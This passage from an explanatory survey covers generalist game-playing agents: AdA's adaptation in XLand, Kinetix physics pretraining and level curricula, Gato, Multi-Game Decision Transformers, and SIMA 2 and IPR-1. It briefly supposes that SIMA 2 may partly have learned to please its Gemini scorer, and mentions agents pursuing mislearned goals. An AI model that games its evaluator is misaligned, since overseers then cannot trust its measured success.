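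On the first trial, AdA is given its goal but not the rules. It tries combinations of objects and either makes the cube by chance or reaches the dead end, after which it can't succeed for the rest of that trial. The world then resets and the lost objects return, but AdA's memory keeps a record of what happened. On the next trial, it can avoid the pair that disappeared and try another. Once it has made the cube, it does so faster and with fewer detours in the remaining trials. An agent earns reward for as long as it holds the cube, so making it sooner raises the score. With eight trials, AdA's score on the last one came close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

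AdA's score on the last trial also rose with the number of trials in more than 80% of the 1,000 generated test tasks, with the biggest improvement between one trial and two. Scores kept improving up to 13 trials, although training episodes never had more than six. With only one trial, AdA performed as well as an agent trained solely on single trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot ability.

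Bauer and colleagues call AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven", which describes the behaviour reasonably well but may suggest more planning than there is. AdA receives the number of trials remaining as an input. An ideal agent might sometimes give up reward on the first of eight trials to gather information, but AdA scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues note that this may be the best policy for these tasks. It may also be an effect of training, which rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards.

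On the project's website, Bauer and colleagues also show four tasks that look identical at the start, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. One only requires the player to bring together two objects of the same colour, while another requires using three rules in sequence. A policy that ignored what happened after its first move could not distinguish the four tasks.

### Larger networks, longer memory and more tasks

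Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters, training each version for 75 billion steps. Larger models performed better, especially on the harder test tasks and with more trials. Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps had a similar effect, even for episodes that would have fitted into a shorter memory.

These comparisons keep the amount of experience equal, but a larger network uses more compute per step. At equal total compute, the smallest transformer could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. Under that limit, performance peaked at around 57 million parameters and fell for larger networks. The team suspects that inefficient code for choosing actions was partly responsible. When they counted only the compute used to update the weights, larger networks still did better, though by a smaller margin. Longer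 memory still helped under both measures of compute.

The team also tested whether broader data helps. They trained networks of two sizes for 25 billion steps on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. The larger pool gave better results on held-out tasks, and the bigger network benefited more. As with the Procgen recordings, variety helped even though the amount of training stayed the same. Even the smaller pool was far larger than the training sets in the Procgen experiments.

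The kind of variety may also matter. When all tasks took place in one empty room, performance fell once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters, but in varied landscapes it kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters. The two groups of agents had different teachers, so the landscapes may not fully explain the difference.

### AdA and human players

To compare AdA with people, the team recruited 100 players and gave them 30 hand-written tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn XLand's controls and mechanics. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player played each task for only one episode, with a set number of trials between one and eight. This produced about 19 results for every combination of task and number of trials.

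Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply. The absolute scores are harder to compare because players reported lag, which may have slowed them down. On some tasks, people and AdA performed very differently. People could solve Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. In that task, the player must use a third object to push two others together, because touching either of the two destroys it. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training tasks. AdA did better than people on a task that required careful handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

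"Human timescale" describes only how quickly AdA adapts after training. Before that, it had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The human players had spent much less time in XLand, but they had a lifetime's experience of the physical world.

AdA can also learn from a demonstration, even though it never saw one in training. The team let an expert control the first trial while AdA received the usual inputs, then let AdA take over. AdA's median score was higher with the demonstration than without it, but still lower than the expert's. Demonstrations worked best for short routes and for tasks with one or two rules. On longer tasks, AdA tended to remember only some of the steps.

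In one navigation task, AdA on its own kept heading left towards a black cube when the goal was a yellow cube on the right. The team thinks AdA may have learned a bias towards black cubes or turning left. This resembles the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, except that AdA received its goal as an input. One human demonstration corrected the mistake.

### How far the results reach, and an open alternative

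AdA's test tasks used new world layouts and new combinations of goals and rules, but the same generator built them from the same colours, shapes and types of condition as the training tasks. The hand-written tasks are more unusual, but they also use XLand's parts. These experiments show that AdA can adapt to new rules within one simulator, but don't test whether it could adapt to a different game or to a robot. A successful human demonstration didn't help AdA solve Spacer Tool, which suggests that rare situations can be too hard for it even within XLand.

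Reproducing the work is also difficult. Training AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including a week to train the teacher, and AdA was still improving when training stopped. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, point out that most academic laboratories could not train on this scale and that XLand is not public.

XLand-MiniGrid is an open alternative to XLand that uses the same kinds of rules and goals on a flat grid. Tasks can have up to 18 rules, including some that lead to dead ends, and the largest ready-made collections contain 3 million tasks. The simulator can run millions of steps per second on graphics chips because it has no 3D physics or camera images. The software comes with a recurrent agent trained by PPO. In preliminary tests, this agent struggled even on the less varied collections, especially with new tasks, so these tests do not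 reproduce AdA's results.

Hoppmann and Scholz, whose 2026 survey traces meta-reinforcement learning from its early methods to AdA, see a further difficulty for work that builds on AdA: large models increasingly show abilities that once required special training, and without precise measures it is hard to tell whether those abilities amount to learning how to learn. AdA's evaluation provides one such measure by recording how the score on the last trial changes as the agent gets more trials.

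## Kinetix: a general agent for 2D physics tasks, then fine-tuned

Kinetix, an open simulator from the University of Oxford, varies the agent's body from level to level as well as the task, whereas XLand players all have much the same body. In the *Kinetix* paper, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of random two-dimensional physics puzzles and trained general agents on them. They tested the agents on 74 hand-made levels, then fine-tuned copies on single levels and compared them with agents trained from scratch.

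### Four kinds of part and one rule

A Kinetix level has only four kinds of entity: circles, convex polygons, joints that link two shapes, and thrusters that push on a shape. Some joints have motors. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and its goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if it succeeds, or −1 if the green shape touches a red one.

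This is enough to describe very different tasks. In a walking task, a green torso on motorised legs might have to reach a blue shape some distance away, and in a grasping task, a motorised claw might have to carry a green ball to a blue target. The hand-made levels include versions of pinball, Lunar Lander and several standard simulated robots. The agent needs no prompt because the goal never changes, but it must work out from the scene what its body can do.

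A new agent rarely makes the right shapes touch by accident, so Matthews and colleagues added a small reward for closing the distance between them:

extra reward = κ × (distance before the step − distance after it)

Here κ is a constant small enough that this reward doesn't outweigh the main one. Moving away from the blue shape gives a negative reward, which matters for one of the fine-tuning results below.

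The physics engine, Jax2D, runs on a GPU and performs the same sequence of calculations for every level, so thousands of different levels can run in parallel. With training included, it ran at 824,000 steps per second on one GPU, compared with 24,000 for a setup using Box2D, an established engine.

A program builds the random levels by adding shapes one at a time. It rejects any level that can be solved by doing nothing, but it can't easily detect impossible levels, so many remain. The agent doesn't train on the hand-made levels, although the program could in principle generate any of them. These levels test whether the agent can handle unusual, purposeful arrangements of familiar parts.

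### The policy and its training

The policy receives each entity as a list of properties such as position, speed, mass and friction. The entities have no meaningful order, so the network is a transformer without positional encodings. Some attention heads compare all the shapes, while others compare only shapes that are touching or connected by joints. Replacing this set of entities with one long flat list significantly reduced performance on medium levels.

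The network is small, with two transformer layers followed by five ordinary layers of 128 units. It has no memory because the whole scene is visible, and without memory it cannot adapt over repeated attempts as AdA does.

Levels come in three sizes, from small (at most one joint and one thruster) to large (up to six joints and two thrusters). Matthews and colleagues trained separate agents on each size for 5 billion steps with PPO, running 2,048 levels in parallel. At the speeds they report, this takes about 35 hours on one GPU for small levels, 45 for medium and 70 for large, a small fraction of what AdA needed.

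### Choosing levels by learnability

Most random levels are either trivial or impossible. To find useful ones, the team used a method called SFL, short for sampling for learnability. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, then

learnability = p(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Learnability | What happens on the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The agent always fails |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | It succeeds once in 20 attempts |
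| 0.5 | 0.25 | It succeeds half the time |
| 1 | 0 | It always succeeds |

The formula is also the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. PPO learns by comparing the result of each attempt with the expected result, so it learns little from a level on which every attempt ends the same way.

About every 67 million steps, SFL tests the current agent on 12,288 random levels and keeps the 1,024 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels then come from these 1,024, and the other half are random. SFL beat purely random sampling at all three level sizes. On the large hand-made levels, the agent trained by random sampling did worse than a policy that takes random actions.

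The team also tried PLR (prioritised level replay) and ACCEL, the regret-based methods from the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, but neither did significantly better than random sampling. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why. On large Kinetix levels, PLR kept prioritising those that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. The prediction errors that PLR uses to estimate regret can stay large on a level where the agent is making no progress.

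Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that PLR produced higher returns than random sampling after 2 billion steps. They measured returns on generated levels, while Matthews and colleagues compared success rates on hand-made ones, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Learnability also has a weakness, because it is zero both for impossible levels and for solvable levels that the agent has never solved. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze has a learnability of 0 even though its regret is 1. SFL's store would therefore exclude the mazes that could correct the mouse's goal, and the mouse would encounter them only in the random half of training.

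The best selection rule also depends on the domain. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares SFL, PLR and ACCEL on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across eleven of the hand-designed test levels, SFL succeeded at least once on only two, PLR on nine and ACCEL on ten.

### Zero-shot results

On the small hand-made levels, the agent soon beat random play and went on to solve most of them zero-shot. The agent trained on medium levels had a lower success rate on the medium test set but still solved a number of its levels. On large levels, progress was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suspect that larger random levels are more often impossible, which leaves less useful experience. In its code repository, FLAIROx's *Kinetix*, the team writes that the agent can solve simple physics problems zero-shot but still struggles with harder tasks.

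Agents trained on medium and large levels could also solve some of the small ones. On a few hand-made levels, however, the success rate fell as training went on.

In a separate test, Matthews and colleagues checked whether the agent could steer an unfamiliar body. They put the body in the middle of the level and fixed the blue shape at the top, out of reach, at a random horizontal position, so the best the agent could do was move directly underneath it. They gave the agent 64 steps to get there, then recorded the body's position over the next 64.

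The body's position closely followed the target's when the body was a car or was driven by thrusters, and somewhat less closely when it was a snake. For bodies drawn from 2,000 random three-part designs, the correlation between the two positions was positive but weaker than for the hand-designed bodies. Random actions produced no correlation.

This test can detect a policy that has only learned to go in one direction, which the standard CoinRun test cannot. A policy that always drove right would end up in the same place wherever the target was, so its correlation would be about zero.

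### Fine-tuning on the large levels

For the main fine-tuning test, Matthews and colleagues took an agent pretrained on random *medium* levels and trained a separate copy on each large hand-made level. They compared these copies with agents trained from scratch on the same levels, running each comparison five times. Averaged over all the large levels, the pretrained agents learned faster and performed better.

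The team examined four levels more closely, and pretraining helped greatly on three. Two of these were hard versions of the hopper and the walker, standard simulated robots with one and two legs. The fine-tuned agents completed both competently, while agents trained from scratch could not consistently complete them. The pretrained agent couldn't solve either level beforehand, so its zero-shot score would have been a poor guide to its value as a starting point for fine-tuning.

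On the fourth level, by contrast, where the agent must use thrusters to steer past large obstacles, fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch. Behaviour learned on random levels may have interfered, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

Some of the benefit may come from training on related bodies, which doesn't require millions of random levels. In another experiment, the team trained one agent on seven recreated robot tasks for 500 million steps in total, and seven specialists for 100 million steps each. The shared agent learned to control all seven bodies, and training on the other bodies helped it learn some tasks, including an easier version of the walker. For a single task, however, training the shared agent was less efficient than training a specialist.

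### Car-Ramp

The clearest case for pretraining is a level called Car-Ramp, in which a car must jump a gap to reach the blue shape. It starts too close to build up enough speed, so it must first back away. The extra reward for closing the distance makes this harder to discover, because reversing reduces the reward immediately and the benefit comes only after a successful jump.

Agents trained from scratch on Car-Ramp for 1 billion steps never reached the target. An agent pretrained on random large levels, but never on Car-Ramp, succeeded in about 5% of attempts. After a small amount of fine-tuning, it could solve the level reliably.

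A success rate of 5% would be useless in a finished product, but it makes a great difference to further training. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One attempt on each of 2,048 parallel copies of the level, the number used in pretraining, would produce about 100 successes. A policy that succeeded on average once in ten million attempts would need about 7 million attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

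Until the car first succeeds, the attempts that go better than expected are mostly those that get a little closer to the gap, so PPO reinforces driving straight at it. Once some attempts earn the full reward, PPO can also reinforce the reversing that came before the jump. The car then reverses more often, which produces more successes to learn from. The learnability formula reflects this process, since raising the success rate from 5% to 50% increases learnability from 0.0475 to 0.25.

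Pretraining has made exploration manageable here, though the agent still needs to explore. This explanation fits Car-Ramp better than the hopper and walker, which the pretrained agent did not solve in zero-shot tests. The agent may have succeeded on those levels too rarely for the tests to show, or it may have learned movements that made the distance reward easier to follow.

Matthews and colleagues warn that such cases are exceptional. Only 2 of the 74 hand-made levels, Car-Ramp and apparently the hard walker, could be solved with pretraining but not by direct training. The Car-Ramp result also comes from a single pretrained agent, so an agent from another pretraining run might have started with a success rate well above or below 5%.

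### Counting the cost of pretraining

The fine-tuned Car-Ramp agent was pretrained for 5 billion steps, five times as many as the agents trained from scratch received in total, so the comparison did not use equal total compute. Another 4 billion steps from scratch might well have made little difference on Car-Ramp, since the first billion produced no successes to learn from. On levels where training from scratch was only slower, more steps could allow those agents to match the fine-tuned ones.

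Pretraining took 5 billion steps, or about 68 million for each of the 74 hand-made levels. It would therefore save experience overall if fine-tuning saved more than 68 million steps per level on average.

### Longer pretraining and steadier learning

Three studies from 2026 use Kinetix to investigate what limits this kind of pretraining. Matthews and colleagues had trained one agent on large levels for more than 5 billion steps and expected further gains. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that performance under the original recipe stops improving after about 5 billion steps and then declines.

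They trace the problem to how PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. If the batch is small and the policy changes a lot, noise can keep the policy from settling on a good solution, even when it is close to one. In a separate set of 512 simulated locomotion tasks, an agent that had stopped improving started improving again as soon as the team limited how far each update could move the policy.

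Running more levels in parallel provides more data for each update. With just over a million levels running at once on 128 GPUs, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps, 200 times the original budget. Testing more candidate levels without training on more at once did not stop performance from plateauing. The main measure was success on random levels like those in training. The hand-made levels showed the same trend with much more noise.

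The 2024 agents were therefore far from the limit of what this training distribution can teach, but going further takes a great deal of training. A trillion steps is 13.5 billion for each of the 74 levels. Starting from the pretrained agent could hardly save that much experience per level, so training it for that long would be worthwhile only if it were used on many more tasks or solved ones that direct training can't.

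Obando-Ceron and colleagues improved the learner without giving it more experience. They found that under PLR, the network's weights kept growing and its predictions became worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones, especially on large levels. They capped the size of the weights and had the network predict a distribution of possible returns instead of a single number. These changes raised performance under random sampling, PLR, SFL and ACCEL.

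Zero-shot transfer between level sizes improved too, most for agents trained on medium and large levels. The changes also reduced forgetting. Matthews and colleagues had earlier trained an agent on small levels, then medium, then small again, and by the end it had lost some of its skill on medium levels. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues repeated this sequence, their modified agent kept more of that skill than the standard one.

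Neither Beukman and colleagues nor Obando-Ceron and colleagues repeated the comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch on the hand-made levels, so it is still unknown whether a much better pretrained agent would solve more than two otherwise unsolved levels. Other researchers mostly use Kinetix as a source of test tasks or recordings. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) uses 12 of its tasks to test a way of correcting robot actions in real time, *DeepPHY* (2025) uses it to test physical reasoning in models that take images and text, and *Vintix II* (2026) includes it as one data domain.

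### When broad training makes it harder to specialise

The third study raises a possible difficulty for fine-tuning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ten sets of tasks in turn, updating the weights throughout. In Kinetix, they varied the number of random levels in each set from 1 to 65,536.

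With 256 levels per set, the agents improved from one new set to the next but forgot much of the first. With 65,536 levels, they stopped making progress on new sets, but their success on the first set rose without further practice on it. In Banyan, a grid world the team designed for these experiments, success on the tenth set reached about 94% at moderate diversity but only 81% at the highest. Larger networks and three standard continual-learning methods did not remove the plateau.

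Seth and colleagues suggest that training on very diverse tasks improves the skills that all the task sets share at the expense of those specific to the latest set. If the same happens in fine-tuning, a broadly pretrained policy could be a good starting point but slow to specialise. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because at high diversity each new set also contained thousands of levels. Matthews and colleagues instead fine-tuned on one level at a time and usually saw faster learning.

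## Gato, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and SIMA 2: learning from recorded behaviour

The agents in XLand and Kinetix learned by playing, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. In 2022, teams at DeepMind and Google Research copied the language-model approach almost directly, turning recordings of behaviour into long sequences of tokens and training a transformer to predict the actions.

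### Behaviour as tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

The team first converted all the data into one format. Text became word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999, and button presses became whole numbers below 1,024. The team squashed continuous values, such as the torque on a joint, into the range from −1 to 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 upwards. A torque of zero therefore became a token of about 32,512. Images were split into patches 16 pixels square. Each time step consisted of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens.

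Gato learned to predict text and action tokens, but not images or sensor readings, from everything earlier in the sequence. To control a robot, it produced the tokens of an action one at a time, and software turned them into a movement.

Two tasks may use the same robot and cameras, so Gato's input also had to indicate which one to perform. In a quarter of the training sequences, the team placed part of another episode of the same task at the front as a prompt. At test time, the prompt was a successful demonstration of the task.

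Most of the data came from specialist reinforcement learning agents, one or more per environment. The team kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return, and trained Gato to imitate them. They limited Gato to 1.18 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot without delay.

Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, all of which were in its training data. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human in 23 games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, so sharing the network with other domains greatly reduced Atari performance. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework.

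### Gato on new tasks

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training. Ideally, Gato would have learned a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, but its input held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration. They therefore fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version on a small number of demonstrations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models pretrained only on data from the task's domain or only on text and images, and trained one model from scratch.

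| Held-out task | Pretraining on all data | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, slightly ahead of same-domain data | Worse than training from scratch |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than same-domain data | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than training from scratch | Worse than training from scratch |

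The team suspects that text and images helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural, and that pretraining did not help with Boxing because the game looks too different from the other data. But pretraining on other Atari games alone did not help with Boxing either.

Fine-tuning worked much better on a real robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. In under three hours, the team collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, then fine-tuned the full-sized Gato on them. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for an imitation policy trained from scratch. Gato's fine-tuning data also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain part of the difference if the other policy lacked them. Gato's pretraining data also already contained nearly all the movements this task needed, which was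 not true of Boxing.

### Asking for a high score

Gato's method requires good recordings. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) wanted their model to learn from bad play as well. Their dataset contained 4.1 billion steps from the whole training history of agents learning 41 Atari games, from poor early play to expert play. They held out five more games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

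Unlike Gato's sequences, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's include the return that the recorded player went on to earn from each point, placed between the observation and the action. The model learns to predict the return from the screen, and then the action from the screen and the return. If the return is high, the model predicts what successful players did.

During a new game, nobody knows the future return, so something has to supply a target. In the original Decision Transformer, a person chooses it, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. Lee and colleagues had the model sample a target at every step, using its own predictions but favouring high returns:

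adjusted log-probability of R = log P(R) + κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

Here P(R) is the predicted probability of the return R, κ is 10, and returns range from −20 to 100.

Suppose the player reaches a fork. In 90% of the recordings, a beginner goes left and earns 10 more points. In the other 10%, an expert goes right and earns 70. A plain imitator would go right only 10% of the time. The 60-point difference adds 10 × 60/120 = 5 to the log-probability of the higher return, which multiplies the odds of choosing 70 over 10 by e⁵, or about 148. Those odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1, so the model chooses 70 and goes right about 94% of the time. (This ignores a cut-off that the team also applied to unlikely values.) A return of 100 would still be an unlikely choice if it almost never occurred in such a position.

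π0.7, a much more recent robot policy, uses a related idea by including labels for the quality of behaviour in its prompts.

The largest model, with 200 million parameters, achieved an interquartile mean score of 126% of human level across the 41 training games, compared with 101% for the recordings. It beat plain imitation with the same architecture in 31 games, though models trained on single games still did better overall. Scores rose steadily as the model grew from 10 million to 40 million to 200 million parameters.

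The weak play was useful training data. A 40-million-parameter return-conditioned model did worse when trained on only the best 10% of episodes than when trained on all of them. Plain imitation improved with this filtering but still did not match the return-conditioned model trained on all the data.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on each of five held-out games, using 1% of that game's recordings, or about 500,000 steps. On all five, it beat the other pretraining methods they tested, and larger models did better. Their baseline trained from scratch used a different learning algorithm, so comparing the model with that baseline does not isolate the benefit of pretraining. They also left open whether the model could play a new game zero-shot.

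### Imitation or value learning

These results seemed to favour predicting actions over learning values. Lee and colleagues trained networks of increasing size with conservative Q-learning, a standard offline reinforcement learning method. Larger networks scored no better on the training games and much worse after fine-tuning. The researchers attributed this to the instability of methods that train value estimates on other value estimates.

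Value learning should still have an advantage over return conditioning when the recordings are poor, because it can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose a game begins with two doors. In the recordings, every player who chose the left door then made a mistake and scored 0, while every player who chose the right door scored 10. Other recordings begin in the room behind the left door and end with a score of 50. A return-conditioned model goes right, because no recorded player chose the left door and then scored 50. A value learner goes left, because its Q-function can carry the value of 50 back from the room to the door.

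Return conditioning can also favour actions whose high returns come from luck. Suppose that going right at the earlier fork is a gamble that yields 70 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The average return is 7, less than the 10 available on the left, but the model would still go right more than 60% of the time.

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed that Q-learning could improve with network size after all. Kumar and colleagues got this result by switching to a larger type of network common in image recognition, having it predict a distribution of returns instead of an average, and keeping the size of its internal features constant. They used recordings from 40 Atari games in two sets, one covering each agent's entire training and the other only the first fifth, before the agent had become good.

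| Training data | Score of the recordings | Scaled Q-learning, 80 million parameters | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, 200 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth only | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |
| Everything | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |

On the weak recordings, Q-learning scored higher than the transformer in 28 of the 40 games, and the transformer did worse overall than the play it learned from. On the full data, Q-learning scored higher in 24 games, and the overall difference was small.

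The networks in this comparison also differed in type and size, and most of the results come from a single training run, so it does not cleanly test the two objectives. Kumar and colleagues argue that the network caused most of the earlier failure, because return conditioning also got worse as that network grew. On that same network, however, Lee and colleagues had found that return conditioning outperformed Q-learning at every size they tested.

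Without pessimism about actions missing from the recordings, the score on the full data fell from 114.1% to 13.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on the five held-out games with 1% of the data. Pretraining raised scores by 45% over training the same method from scratch, and the fine-tuned model did 82% better on average than the other methods. They transferred only the part of the network that processes images and started the rest from random weights, so this is evidence that visual features transfer, but not that a policy does.

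The team also tried online fine-tuning on altered versions of three games used in pretraining, such as Breakout with most of its bricks invisible. The pretrained network did better after 3 million frames than a standard single-game agent did after 50 million. On Space Invaders, a new game, online fine-tuning worked poorly with every pretrained network they tried. They suspect that pretraining on recordings had not taught the networks to explore, a skill they don't need when fine-tuned on recordings.

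The Procgen experiments seem to show the opposite, because imitation beat offline reinforcement learning on unseen levels even when half-skilled play was mixed in. The Atari scores in the table, however, come from games in the training data. The results suggest that value learning makes better use of weak recordings of familiar games than imitation does, but not that it generalises better zero-shot. The choice between the two methods matters much less when the recordings are good.

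Both kinds of model also generally don't use reward at test time to correct themselves, a limitation that *Vintix II* points out in work like Gato. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) similarly found that an agent for robots, games and software rarely recovered from mistakes when trained by imitation alone. SIMA 2 learns first by imitation and then from reward.

### Starting from a language model

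Gato had to learn language, vision and control from random weights. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) identifies the computation needed to train general policies from scratch as a bottleneck, and says this led researchers to start building on models pretrained on text and images.

Google DeepMind's SIMA project, whose agents follow instructions in 3D video games, illustrates the change. The first SIMA, from 2024, learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so it could not understand words outside them. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that an agent trained on all but one game did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained specifically on it. This is good transfer, but the specialist was a weak baseline by human standards.

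*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) instead starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also accepts images. SIMA 2 takes images of the screen as input and writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. A keyboard and mouse work for almost any computer game, so this partly avoids the problem of having no common vocabulary of actions.

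Most of SIMA 2's training data was human play in seven commercial games and three research simulators. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so the instruction always came before the action. Human play contains no written reasoning, so the team had the larger Gemini Pro add plausible thoughts and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. They also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities. After this imitation training, SIMA 2 trained with online reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

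In the training games, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people knew the games but had the same time limits as the agent, sometimes only three seconds, and they did better without those limits.

Gemini could not play these games well without the extra training. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Pro 7.0%, so the pretrained model alone did not account for SIMA 2's success. Those were 2025 models, and language models have since become much better at unfamiliar interactive games.

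The results also do not show how much the pretrained model contributed, since SIMA 2 had new data and a reinforcement learning stage that the first SIMA lacked. But some abilities almost certainly came from Gemini. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. It could also act on a sketch or a pair of emojis, and when told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one.

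Fine-tuning also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model, by 8% on a coding benchmark, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on graduate-level science questions. The drop in science seems substantial, although the team calls the regression minor.

### Games and worlds outside the training data

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, neither of which was in its gameplay data. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 kinds of task, while the first SIMA did so on only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

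For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. People learn a game's basics within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts. The participants succeeded on 32% of attempts at 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of attempts at 16 Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 initially performs almost as well as a human newcomer. However, people more often ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to explore badly, so similar scores may reflect quite different abilities.

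"Held out" also has a weaker meaning here than it did for Gato. The internet is full of text and pictures about Minecraft, so Gemini probably knew a lot about the game before SIMA 2 first played it. ASKA, which first became available in June 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar content, though it shares some activities with the training games, such as gathering wood and crafting tools.

The team also tried SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a description or an image. SIMA 2 could navigate to named landmarks, even though it had trained only in games and simulators. The team did not measure a success rate for these demonstrations, which mainly involved navigation.

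### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then fine-tunes SIMA 2 on the scored attempts.

The team first tested this on a fixed set of ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them, but eventually passed them all. Its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

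However, Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the practice tasks, provides stronger evidence. With a person giving instructions, the improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

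SIMA 2 practised in cities generated by Genie 3 and then improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes as well. Gemini again scored the attempts. If the improvement holds up under independent scoring, generated worlds could supply practice data far more cheaply than human players can.

### A thousand games

Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, a group outside Google, tested a similar idea on many more games in *IPR-1* (2026). They collected more than 1,000 games, including 863 for old consoles, and recorded four minutes of human play in each. Their agent starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes text and images.

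The same key can mean "jump" in one game and "tilt the camera" in another, so the team replaced key presses with a learned set of action codes intended to represent similar movements in different games. The language model generates several sequences of these codes. A second network, called a world model, predicts the outcome of each sequence, and the agent carries out the one with the highest predicted value. These predictions also provide the reward for training the language model.

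The action codes gave only a slight advantage. On ten held-out games, the world model predicted the next frames better with the codes than with key presses or verbal commands on most measures, but worse on one.

The main comparison used 200 games. Survival measures how long the agent stays alive, curiosity measures how widely it explores, and utility measures how well it achieves the game's goal. Each score is normalised against human play.

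| Policy | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B without game training | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after imitation | 0.099 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5, prompted to pursue the goal | 0.108 | 0.185 | 0.371 |
| PPO, trained for utility | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.534 |
| IPR-1 | 0.252 | 1.173 | 0.493 |

IPR-1 had the best overall ranking of any agent and beat GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. Starting from a language model gave a more versatile agent here, but ordinary PPO, with no language model, was better at achieving the games' goals, the measure that most players would care about.

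Zhang and colleagues trained IPR-1 on increasingly large sets of games and tested it zero-shot on 50 others. All three scores rose with the number of training games. This is evidence that broad data helps, but some of the 50 may have closely resembled training games, because old console games often have sequels and versions for several machines.

In a further experiment, scored on a different scale, training the language model directly with PPO raised its utility from 0.89 to 1.23, but imitation followed by PPO lowered it to 0.77. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor demonstrations overwrote useful knowledge from pretraining. Imitation alone barely changed utility in this experiment but doubled it in the main comparison, so the damage may depend heavily on the games and the recordings.

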